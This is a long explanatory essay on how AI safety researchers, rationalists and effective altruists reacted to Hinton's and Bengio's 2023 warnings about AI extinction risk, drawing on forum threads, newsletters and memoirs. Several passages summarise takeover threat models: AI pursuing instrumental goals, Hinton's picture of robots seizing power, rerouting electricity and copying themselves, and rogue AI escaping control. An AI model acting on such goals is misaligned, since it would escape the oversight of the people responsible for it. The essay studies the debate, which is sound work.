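# How long-time AI safety researchers received Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's 2023 warnings

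## Who had been warning about AI before 2023, and what changed that May

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, warned publicly that artificial intelligence could threaten the survival of humanity. Deep learning is the method behind today's AI systems. Engineers train a large network of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, until it performs well, instead of writing out rules for the machine. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on it. Small groups of researchers and writers had already argued for ten to twenty years that AI posed an existential risk (often shortened to x-risk), a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most of the AI profession had paid them little attention, including Bengio, who once put the worry down to science fiction, and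 Hinton, who had thought machines that could pose such a risk were decades away.

These long-time safety researchers, the people who had worked on catastrophic AI risk or argued about it publicly before 2023, responded in different ways. Some were grateful, some felt vindicated, and some invoked Hinton's and Bengio's names. Others quarrelled over credit, resented how late the two had joined them, worried about what would happen to the older arguments, or criticized the two men's own plans for safe AI.

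### Three overlapping groups

People worried about AI before any organisation took up the problem. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a 1965 remark by I. J. Good that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Continuous work on the problem began around 2000.

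The warnings began with what became the rationalist community, the network around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well. Blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 onward provided the forum's initial content. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. They first meant to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, and the institute's mission only later became reducing the risk from an unfriendly one. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares was its executive director in 2023.

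Effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with the resources they have, became closely involved with AI safety around 2013. Its best-known thinkers on AI were Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom was writing about the subject before the movement existed. His 2003 paper introduced the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. His institute opened in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. EA's distinctive contribution was money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The next year it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, the company that would later release ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research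 Center in 2021, moved between EA circles and the AI laboratories. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) identifies him by an influential 2016 safety paper he wrote with Dario Amodei, who later founded the AI company Anthropic.

University researchers were the last group to join in large numbers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger within about a year of Bostrom's book, according to David Krueger's memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was founded in 2016. Krueger himself learned about deep learning from Hinton's online course in late 2012 and joined the University of Montreal in 2013, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to humanity's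 replacement, or never have given the matter much thought, and he writes that it mostly turned out to be the last.

These groupings are rough. Bostrom belongs to at least two, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded projects in all three. The division is still useful because some groups had more access to the pioneers than others. A Montreal student could argue with Bengio over drinks or on the laboratory's mailing list, but few people who wrote on LessWrong had ever been able to get his attention.

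### The argument they had in common

Nearly all of those who warned about AI before 2023 would have accepted roughly the following argument. Human brains are physical systems, so nothing in principle stops engineers from building a machine more capable than people at almost everything. Companies and armies will want such a machine to pursue goals by itself, because that makes it more useful. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to keep running and to gather resources, since it can achieve little without either. Steve Omohundro made this point in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and later writers call these aims instrumental goals. The outcome then depends largely on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and nobody has a reliable method for aligning a system smarter than its overseers. If the machine's goals differ from what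 people intend, and it is more capable than the people trying to correct it, it could permanently escape their control.

A mismatch can arise because people ask for the wrong thing. In an example from Bengio's later writing, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population. A mismatch can also arise even when people ask for the right thing. If engineers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and the exit happens to be green in every training maze, the system may learn to seek green things instead. Researchers use the term inner misalignment when training produces a system with goals other than the ones its designers trained it on.

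The groups agreed much less about how likely all this was, or where the main danger lay. Krueger says he was never quite convinced that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over the world, though he saw many ways people could build ones that did through recklessness or negligence. In an email to Bengio's research group around 2015, which his memoir reprints, he ranked political change above technical research because he thought competition would push nations and companies to use powerful AI regardless of the long-term risk. Given such differences, a researcher could later welcome Hinton's and Bengio's conclusion and still think their reasoning was wrong.

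### From the pause letter to the Statement

The events of spring 2023 began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Dated 22 March, it called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Bengio is listed first among the prominent signatories, who also include Russell, Soares, Tallinn and Omohundro. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, dates his signature to 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Hinton did not sign because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while Google still employed him.

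Bengio signed the letter without adopting the older groups' view. In April, he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the speed of recent progress had changed his mind. He wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, though he did call it likely that malicious or careless people would cause harm with such tools. He thought it important to study systems that turn out harmful despite their programmers' aims, but he kept his distance from "long-termism", the view, common in effective altruism, that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

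On Monday 1 May, *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. The same day, he objected on Twitter to the suggestion that he had left to attack Google. DW quoted him as writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". In further tweets, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction collected, he acknowledged that he might have overreacted and said he was "just correcting a nuance".

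Hinton's reasons overlapped with the old argument more than Bengio's did at that point. Speaking to *MIT Technology Review*, he imagined robots that adopt the subgoal of getting more power, reroute electricity to their own chips and then make copies of themselves. This is Omohundro's point about resources in plain terms. A reader copied the passages into the LessWrong thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*.

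Two days later Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but he still named misuse as his main concern, citing destabilised democracies, cyber attacks and disinformation (O'Brien 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). He did not make loss of control his central subject until 22 May, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. There he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argued that if brains are biological machines, engineers can in principle match human learning. A computer with human-level learning would generally surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any person. Anyone who gave such a system goals that did not strictly include the well-being of humanity would have a potentially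 rogue AI. Bengio wrote that this might happen because someone builds one in order to kill, because a system develops instrumental goals that nobody intended, or because competition favours ever more autonomous systems.

A long-time safety researcher would have recognised nearly every step of Bengio's argument. Bengio acknowledged the earlier work, writing that "over two decades of work in AI safety" suggested alignment was hard and citing Bostrom and Russell, among others. He also thanked Hinton and Krueger for comments on the draft.

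On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single 22-word sentence said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and noted that LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signature by email or personal contact. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee about having initiated the statement. The organisers showed it early on to Hinton and a few other prominent experts, then took it to the laboratories,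 and the pioneers' names helped attract more signatures.

The Statement asks for much less than the March letter did, proposing neither a pause nor a law. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, and that the sentence was meant to unite people who disagreed about the specific dangers. Its wording therefore doesn't show which dangers any one signatory had in mind. One commenter in *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong thread about the announcement, pointed out that public discussion of "extinction" ranged over deepfakes, autonomous weapons and designer pathogens, and doubted that many signatories meant Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine that would use people's atoms for something else.

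There was also open hostility, much of it from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. They have often been at odds with researchers who work on extinction risk. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the signatories to people who shout about a monster to draw attention away from their own data theft and pollution.

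### What the surviving reactions can show

Most of the evidence for how safety researchers took these events comes from forum threads, which are useful because the comments are dated and few people polished them. In the thread on Hinton's resignation, someone urged the alignment community to contact him and coordinate messaging, and another user replied that Yudkowsky had already done so on Twitter, almost at once. The longest exchange in that thread is about whether Hinton had been right to say in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, not about extinction or Google. In the thread on the Statement, a commenter who had called the event historic later added that this might not be true, or might not last.

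But the few people who commented in the resignation thread were self-selected LessWrong readers. Karma, the vote score of a post or comment on LessWrong or the EA Forum, reflects the views of more people, but still only those who were reading, and approving of a post is not the same as believing it. On the EA Forum, a user called Violet Hour explained that they had upvoted a post because it said honestly what many people felt, but had cast a separate vote to disagree with it. A high score on a grateful or angry post in 2023 therefore shows that readers were glad somebody had written it, not necessarily that they agreed with it.

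Newsletters give a fuller and steadier view, but only one person's. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter from the week of the Statement, *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*, has separate headings for Hinton's remarks on alignment and for the signatures. It records what a close follower of the field thought worth reporting within days, but it isn't evidence of his readers' views.

In interviews, the journalist chooses who speaks and about what. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes conversations with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. The journalist asked whether later political setbacks had changed their minds, so the answers are good evidence of their morale then, but not of what anyone felt in May 2023.

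Memoirs have the opposite problem, because they are written with hindsight. *Diary of a Doomer* is unusually easy to check for this because Krueger includes an email from around 2015 alongside his memories. He recalls an early conversation over drinks in which he told labmates that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", but admits that he does not remember it very well. The email is more reliable and milder. In it, he wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He also says in a footnote that he used to believe he was the first person to enter AI research largely out of fear of extinction, until he learned that Owain Evans, once his internship supervisor, had done so a couple of years before him.

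All of these sources are probably biased in the same way, because a researcher who had waited ten years for a Turing laureate to take the problem seriously had good reason to keep any resentment private, at least for a while. The public record from May 2023 is therefore likely to be warmer than private reactions were.

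## Gratitude and relief in the first weeks

Most of what safety researchers and their readers wrote about Hinton and Bengio in May 2023 was friendly, for different reasons. Some thanked Hinton for taking a risk. Others were relieved, which had more to do with their own experience than with him. Someone who has spent ten years hearing that their work is science fiction will feel better when a famous scientist agrees with it, even if he never meant to do them a favour. Still others were pleased to have an ally whom politicians and journalists would listen to.

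Gratitude, relief and pleasure in gaining an ally are easy to confuse in a two-line comment. A rough test is to ask what would have spoiled the feeling. Gratitude makes little sense if Hinton lost nothing by speaking out. A relieved researcher would still be relieved after learning that, but not after learning that a newspaper had misquoted him. Pleasure in an ally lasts only as long as other people listen to the ally. By this test, the comments from that month contain little gratitude, a fair amount of relief and a great deal of pleasure in an ally.

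### Thanks, and what Hinton had risked

The closest thing to thanks for Hinton is a comment under *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, which Adam Shai posted on LessWrong on 1 May. The commenter called the resignation "based as hell", internet slang for admirably indifferent to what other people think, but had just said that Hinton could not excuse his life's work by claiming that someone else would have done it. Another reader linked to a 2015 *New Yorker* article in which Hinton told Bostrom that he kept doing the research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. "Hinton seems to be more responsible now!" the reader wrote, a compliment that implies he was less responsible before.

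By his own account, Hinton had not risked much. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he was 75, that his memory was getting worse and that it was time to retire. On CNN he said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He could still lose some standing among his colleagues. Two days after the *New York Times* interview, the machine learning professor Pedro Domingos reminded his Twitter followers that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton replied that for a long time most people had thought the earth was flat. That kind of exchange would have been riskier for a younger researcher than for a retired Turing laureate.

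One argument that week was over whether to be grateful for whatever Hinton did or to expect more of him. In another interview, he had said he planned to watch Netflix, spend time with his children and work on his forward-forward algorithm, a proposed way to train neural networks. A LessWrong commenter found this "a little sad", but added that gaining Hinton's credibility was already amazing. Another commenter replied that many people would have retired ten years earlier, that anything Hinton did was more than duty required, and that there should be "no hint of obligation". The first commenter partly agreed, but said Hinton's case felt different because he had helped bring the field to this point.

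The two of them disagreed about whether the warning was a gift or an obligation. People don't usually thank someone for meeting an obligation, so a reader who thought Hinton owed the world a warning could be very glad of it without feeling grateful to him.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings also prompted thanks to people who had worked on AI risk before them. On the day of the Statement on AI Risk, or soon after, the entrepreneur and former poker player Cate Hall wrote that she was "flooded with love and gratitude" for friends and acquaintances who had worked on the problem for a decade while others mocked or ignored them. Mowshowitz reprinted her words in *AI #14*.

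### Relief that the mockery might stop

Like Hall, others mentioned mockery when they reacted to the Statement. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer and long-time LessWrong reader, wrote that people who had met the idea of extinction risk with nothing but "snark and belittling" would now have to respond differently. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira declared the era of character assassination over. Mowshowitz, who collected both remarks, told them such attacks would not end while humans lived. But he was also relieved. In his introduction he noted that this time nobody laughed when the question came up at the White House, and wrote that the Statement "gives one hope".

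None of these people was reacting to new information about AI. Crowley and Shapira already believed the argument, and the Statement added nothing to it, but they expected others to treat them differently for believing it. Hinton and Bengio were the two most famous people in the field, so it was awkward to call someone a crank for agreeing with them.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expressed the most relief. He said that fears of extinction had largely won the public debate, and that people should stop arguing with the remaining sceptics and work on solutions. Mowshowitz thought it was too early to say the debate was won, but agreed with the advice. Daniel Eth, another writer on AI risk, called the debate one of those struggles that never end. All three wanted more effort to go into solutions, but they disagreed about how long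 the relief would last.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread on Bengio's essay about rogue AI had a more personal reason for relief. In 2014, as a master's student, the commenter had presented a paper at a Canadian AI conference in Montreal where Bengio gave a tutorial, and had asked him during questions about the danger of an unfriendly AI. The commenter, whose memory was vague in places, recalled that Bengio jokingly asked whether the student was a journalist, then gave a hedged answer about how far current AI was from such concerns. Nine years later, the commenter wrote that it was good to see him taking the matter much more seriously. With no apparent bitterness, the commenter then counted how many of deep learning's "godfathers" had now come round (about half, if Jürgen Schmidhuber belongs on the list) and hoped they would bring some of their colleagues with them, or at least make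 safety work more respectable among machine learning researchers.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes one of the most widely read rationalist blogs, had already felt relief before Hinton resigned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023) he wrote that people had changed their minds because OpenAI had released GPT-4 and it was very good, whereas he had always imagined that it would take a disaster, perhaps an AI destroying a city. He was now starting to worry that the public would become so frightened that it banned AI forever. He opposed a permanent ban because he thought AI could also end most of the world's current problems, and he wanted ten or twenty years of very slow progress instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For May 2023* (2023) he had too many new believers to list, so he sent readers to the Statement, which had Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top.

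Mowshowitz expected no thanks in return. In the first week after the Statement, he warned readers of his newsletter that, as with Covid, people would adopt their old position and treat them as the crazy ones for having said it too early. His example was Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who had just described a "quiet middle" of AI researchers between two loud groups, one worried about safety and the other about ethics. "It's fine," Mowshowitz wrote. "Those who know, know." He aimed his resentment at people who had moved towards the safety researchers' position but still kept their distance from the researchers themselves, and not at Hinton or Bengio.

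### A useful ally

Most of the remaining comments are about what Hinton and Bengio could do. The EA Forum post on Hinton's resignation drew only three comments, none of which thanked him. One commenter wished that someone would get him to talk for at least three hours with Paul Christiano or another experienced alignment researcher. Another passed on Hinton's correction about Google and recommended an essay on the physicist Leo Szilard and the whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg, two earlier insiders who had come to fear the weapons programmes they worked on. The third linked to an interview that seemed to foreshadow the news.

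Readers of Bengio's essay were warmer and more explicit about why. The first commenter called it great, saw it as clear evidence that Bengio understood the arguments, and thought it might serve as an introduction for newcomers because it was a good length and avoided jargon and in-jokes. The commenter also found it "uniquely useful" because it came from "an AI person instead of an AI safety person". Several safety researchers had already written much the same thing, but an outsider could have attributed their views to the preoccupations of a small group.

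Other readers valued specific points Bengio had made. One welcomed his argument that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, a point the reader considered "currently in want of a champion". The reader went further than Bengio, reasoning that the first well-behaved systems might be too weak or disorganised to stop the creation of bad ones, and might even build them by mistake, so limits on AI training would still matter after someone had solved alignment. Having Bengio on record made it easier to raise an argument the reader thought other safety researchers neglected.

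Readers on LessWrong praised Bengio but also criticized his arguments in detail, as they would a new colleague's. One hoped he would engage further, because inner misalignment still seemed to be missing. Another thought it was great that eminent scientists had joined in, then listed points of disagreement in case anyone wanted to raise them with Bengio directly. Bengio had taken two decades of safety work as a sign that alignment was hard, but this reader pointed out that the alignment community had been small all that time and wondered what a much larger one could have done. A third commenter was gloomier, arguing that companies and governments have tended to become less aligned as they grow, despite centuries of regulation and lawmaking. This commenter was still glad that Bengio had drawn the parallel with corporations.

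Mowshowitz put Hinton's name in the title of his newsletter for 4 May. Four weeks later he gave a section to a lecture in which Hinton told AI developers to put about as much effort into keeping their systems under control as into improving them. Mowshowitz argued that this might be reasonable, though he expected many people to disagree. He wrote that every organisation spends a large share of its resources on keeping its own members roughly on task, and that societies that tried to cut back on this did badly. OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for months of safety checks, and he thought the product would have been impossible if that work had been even moderately less effective. He said he had changed his mind on this recently and hadn't seen others make the point.

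Mowshowitz was less impressed by Bengio, who had told the BBC that he felt lost. Bengio did not seem to him to be thinking as clearly as Hinton, and sounded more like someone who had realised that things were going badly wrong. This was a little harsh, since Bengio had published a series of numbered definitions and claims about rogue AI ten days before the newsletter came out. The remark also shows that little of Mowshowitz's approval was gratitude, because Bengio's distress would have counted in Bengio's favour if Mowshowitz had been thanking people for the courage to admit a mistake.

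The Center for AI Safety gave the plainest response. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #5* led with Hinton in early May but neither thanked him nor claimed that he had proved the center right. The staff reported his regret, his guess that AI would be smarter than a human in 5 to 20 years, and his suggestion that the United States and China might reach an agreement, as they could over nuclear weapons, because a machine takeover would be bad for both. They then listed other people who were speaking up, including the founders of DeepMind and the investor Warren Buffett. The newsletter was written for the general public, so its reserve is little evidence of how the staff felt. It does show that they thought Hinton was useful for explaining the danger to people who had never heard of the center.

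### Checking that Hinton meant it

On 4 May Kaj Sotala, who had been writing about AI risk for more than a decade, collected Hinton's recent statements in a LessWrong post after seeing people doubt that Hinton was really worried. Some suspected that *The New York Times* had distorted its interview with him to suit an anti-technology agenda. When a reader asked where he had seen these doubts, Sotala cited some Reddit comments, which had since proved hard to find, and at least one Facebook friend.

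Rationalists had their own reason to be wary of the article, because its author, Cade Metz, had earlier written a piece about Scott Alexander that many of them considered unfair. A commenter under *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* reminded the others of it. Hinton had also publicly corrected Metz's account of why he left Google, so the suspicion had some basis.

Sotala answered it with long extracts, many of them from video. The most useful was a CBS interview from 25 March, in which Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "somewhere between 1% and 100%" and said only that it was not inconceivable. The interview came five weeks before the *Times* article, so Metz could not have invented the concern. In a later video interview, Hinton said he now took existential risk seriously and thought it fairly close. He compared people facing a much smarter machine to a two-year-old who is asked to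 choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise he can have neither. Sotala also included Hinton's tweets, which reached readers without going through a journalist.

Sotala also kept quotations that were inconvenient for his own side. On CNN, Hinton said a second reason he hadn't signed the pause letter was that people in China would not stop if Americans did. He told another interviewer that stopping might be quite sensible but that it was completely naive to expect it. One reader went back to the original interview to check a quotation about Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher forced out of Google. Hinton had said that concerns like hers were less "existentially serious" than his own. Sotala had put an omission mark at the end of the passage, and the reader worried that others would suspect Sotala of having cut something harsher. Sotala and the reader wanted to know exactly what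 Hinton had said before they relied on him.

The post was popular. Of the fifty or so posts that appeared on LessWrong between midday on 3 May and the end of 5 May, only Christiano's offer of prizes for solving a mathematical problem has a higher karma score.

| LessWrong post, 3–5 May 2023 | Karma |
|---|---|
| Christiano's prizes for matrix completion problems | 164 |
| Sotala's collection of Hinton's statements | 148 |
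| Richard Ngo on how to define and predict human-level AI | 142 |
| Mowshowitz's newsletter with Hinton in the title | 80 |
| A request for a list of notable people who believe in AI x-risk | 14 |
| An appeal to people at AI laboratories to quit | −29 |

The scores fit a readership that cared more about Hinton's opinion than about his resignation. An accurate record of what he thought scored 148 points. Readers who mainly admired him for leaving an AI company might have shown some sympathy for a post, four days later, that urged others to do the same, but that post (bottom row) scored below zero. It may simply have been a bad post. The scores also come from an undated copy of the site's archive, so they may include votes that readers cast months or years later.

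### Help or management?

Several people felt that someone had to talk to Hinton first. A LessWrong reader wanted the alignment community to "coordinate messaging" with him because he had "suddenly become the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk". When told that Yudkowsky had already replied to Hinton on Twitter, the reader doubted that Hinton had seen the reply and hoped someone more persistent would try. The doubt was reasonable, since Hinton said he was receiving a request to talk every two minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that those he had agreed to advise included Elon Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House.

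One can read the wish to reach Hinton as an offer of help. He was about to advise a government on a subject he had taken seriously for only a few months. He said that he was no expert on regulation, that he had no solution, and that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized" machines were getting smarter than people. Others had spent years on the objections he was about to hear. The EA Forum's suggestion of three hours with Christiano fits this reading well, because Christiano was a working researcher and a conversation of that length would have let Hinton push back rather than just learn a slogan. Krueger had argued with Bengio in much the same way for years, and nobody would call those arguments public relations.

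The other reading is that they wanted to manage him. "Messaging" is a word from political campaigns, and the LessWrong reader wanted to contact Hinton because he was famous, not because he had got something wrong or asked for information. The reader didn't suggest that the alignment community might learn from Hinton, although he knew more about neural networks than almost anyone in it. Hinton also kept saying things that campaigners would have preferred him not to say. He had praised Google's conduct and called a halt to AI development unrealistic while the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures for one.

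Some safety researchers may also have welcomed Hinton and Bengio warmly in May 2023 for tactical reasons. Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and was the first employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that spring that LeCun had once held thoughtful views on AI risk, but that safety experts were then so rude to him that his arguments got worse. Critch feared the same would happen with the heads of the AI laboratories. Mowshowitz, who discussed this in *AI #14*, did not think rudeness excused LeCun, but agreed that people should be kinder because it helps. Anyone who accepted Critch's account had a reason to be warm to Hinton and Bengio, whatever they felt about them.

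On balance, the EA Forum request looks like help and the LessWrong one looks more like management, though the poster may only have chosen a clumsy word. Managing Hinton would have been counterproductive. Readers had valued Bengio's essay because he was not part of their community, and Hinton would have lost the same advantage if he had repeated a safety group's lines, since critics who already called the warnings hype would have noticed.

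Safety researchers did reach Hinton before the end of May, since the organisers of the Statement on AI Risk showed it to him early on. But if anyone tried to tell him what to say, he didn't follow their advice. In the lecture that Mowshowitz covered, Hinton suggested that AI systems might already have something like subjective experience, an idea likely to make a sceptical audience more sceptical. He also said that if superintelligence was five years away, the problem could not be left to philosophers and needed people with practical experience. Although Bostrom and Ord are both philosophers, Mowshowitz reported the remark without objecting, and he introduced the lecture by saying that Hinton "continues to be pure fire".

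## Whether eminent names are good evidence for AI risk

Once safety researchers were sure that Hinton and Bengio meant what they said, many of them cited the two men to people outside the field. Their argument had four steps:

1. Hinton and Bengio understand deep learning as well as anyone alive.
2. They had reasons not to be alarmed, since they had built their careers on the technology and had set the worry aside for years.
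3. They are alarmed anyway.
4. People who cannot judge the technology for themselves should therefore take the risk more seriously than they did.

"More seriously" could mean that extinction risk has become a respectable subject, which nobody can dismiss as science fiction. It could also mean that the danger is more likely to be real than outsiders had thought. If two of the field's most famous scientists are sincerely worried, that is nearly enough to make the subject respectable. Whether the danger is more likely to be real also depends on whether Hinton and Bengio are good judges of where AI is heading, and on how many equally good judges disagree with them.

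### The names in use

An EA Forum user called jai made the argument in an article a few days after Hinton's resignation, and later in a short video script. The script opens with the 2018 Turing Award and quotes Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. It then quotes LeCun, who had called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. jai answered that LeCun was misrepresenting the field "whether he realizes it or not", because his two fellow laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the concern.

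Five famous people can't refute the claim that few experts worry. They do refute the claim that no real expert worries, and jai concluded little more than that. In the script, jai grants that people could raise other objections to the idea of extreme risk, and rules out only the objection that "it's a fringe idea that actual AI experts do not take seriously".

On 3 May, a LessWrong user asked for a *List of notable people who believe in AI x-risk* to help persuade others, explaining that the debate was heating up and that many people rely on authority figures to know what to believe. Scott Alexander had made a similar list in 2015. One commenter started a shared spreadsheet, and another advised putting first the names most likely to sway an audience that needed such a list. That commenter said Elon Musk should not be at the top, or perhaps on the list at all. This advice makes sense for persuasion,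 but a list of believers doesn't show how many experts disagree.

Organisers also used famous names to recruit others. The Center for AI Safety wanted the Statement on AI Risk to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it. A researcher who keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish needs this knowledge, and a list of names provides it whether or not the experts are right about the risks.

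In late May, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, sent Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brownell (2023) reported in *Doom, Inc* that Tegmark was asking Brena to sign the Statement to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Brena had signed the March pause letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He considered signing the Statement too, but decided not to. He did not think the idea of extinction was scientifically well founded, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after Covid.

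Bengio himself asked Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who later also won the Turing Award, to sign the pause letter. Sutton told Brownell that he "wasn't interested at all".

The organisers of the Statement were also selective. Someone helping them explained on LessWrong that they published only names above a certain bar, partly to give the letter greater authority.

Given this kind of recruitment, 350 signatures are not 350 separate judgements, because anyone who signed because Hinton had signed adds no evidence. Signatories also meant different things by signing. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of the pause letter's earliest signatories, found a wide range of reasons for signing and said that "almost certainly" not everyone on the list was convinced of existential risk. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the Statement, soon wrote on his blog that he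 had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not to the word "extinction".

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton clearly understands deep learning, but it is less clear that he can forecast its effects. By 2023 he had made one forecast that people could check. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

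One commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* could remember only one of Hinton's predictions, which was about radiologists. The commenter proposed testing it by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, except where regulations require a trained physician. Someone who doubted this would happen offered a friendly bet, but the commenter turned out to doubt it too.

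That date has now passed, and hospitals still compete for radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026), published in the month the commenter had named, reports a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technicians run the scanners and don't interpret the images, so their shortage is weak evidence against Hinton.

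A young physician wrote in The New Republic of knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's that AI would replace radiologists. In May 2025 Hinton admitted that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). A commenter in the 2023 thread had already made a similar distinction, writing that deep learning did beat the average radiologist on many tasks but that Hinton was "completely wrong on the societal impact".

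The economist Joshua Gans, who was there in 2016, recalls that Bengio and Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that nobody challenged his forecast. Their silence doesn't mean they agreed, but two of the most accomplished people in the field did not object to a claim that a hospital administrator might have questioned.

How much this counts against the 2023 warnings depends on which part of the forecast failed. Hinton was roughly right about what networks would learn to do with images but wrong about hospitals, where radiologists also carry out procedures and doctors who save time on one task tend to spend it on more work. His expertise covers what networks will learn to do, but a warning that AI could escape human control also depends on how companies and governments will behave.

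Hinton's forecasts have erred in both directions, which makes him a poor guide to dates but doesn't suggest a habit of exaggerating. The date he gave for AI overtaking radiologists was too early and, by his own account, the date he once expected for machines smarter than people was too late.

Critics have still used the error against him. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt cited it as a reason to doubt AI "doomerism". Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist came up with it. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said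 nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

This reply makes the figure less authoritative. If the figure isn't a forecast, outsiders have no expert estimate to defer to, only a scientist's word that the danger is more than negligible. That may be enough to deter people from taking the risk, and it is certainly enough to make the subject respectable.

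### LeCun, Sutton and the question of whom to count

Anyone who defers to Turing laureates must account for the disagreement of LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio. The New Statesman reported in June 2023 that he thought the fears entirely unfounded. Later that year he accepted that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but thought they were wrong and attributed their views partly to an "unwarranted superiority complex" (VentureBeat). Sutton, who had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark, told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." He added that Hinton and Bengio had not supplied a worthwhile one either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun's probability of catastrophe, effectively zero, with the 99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety.

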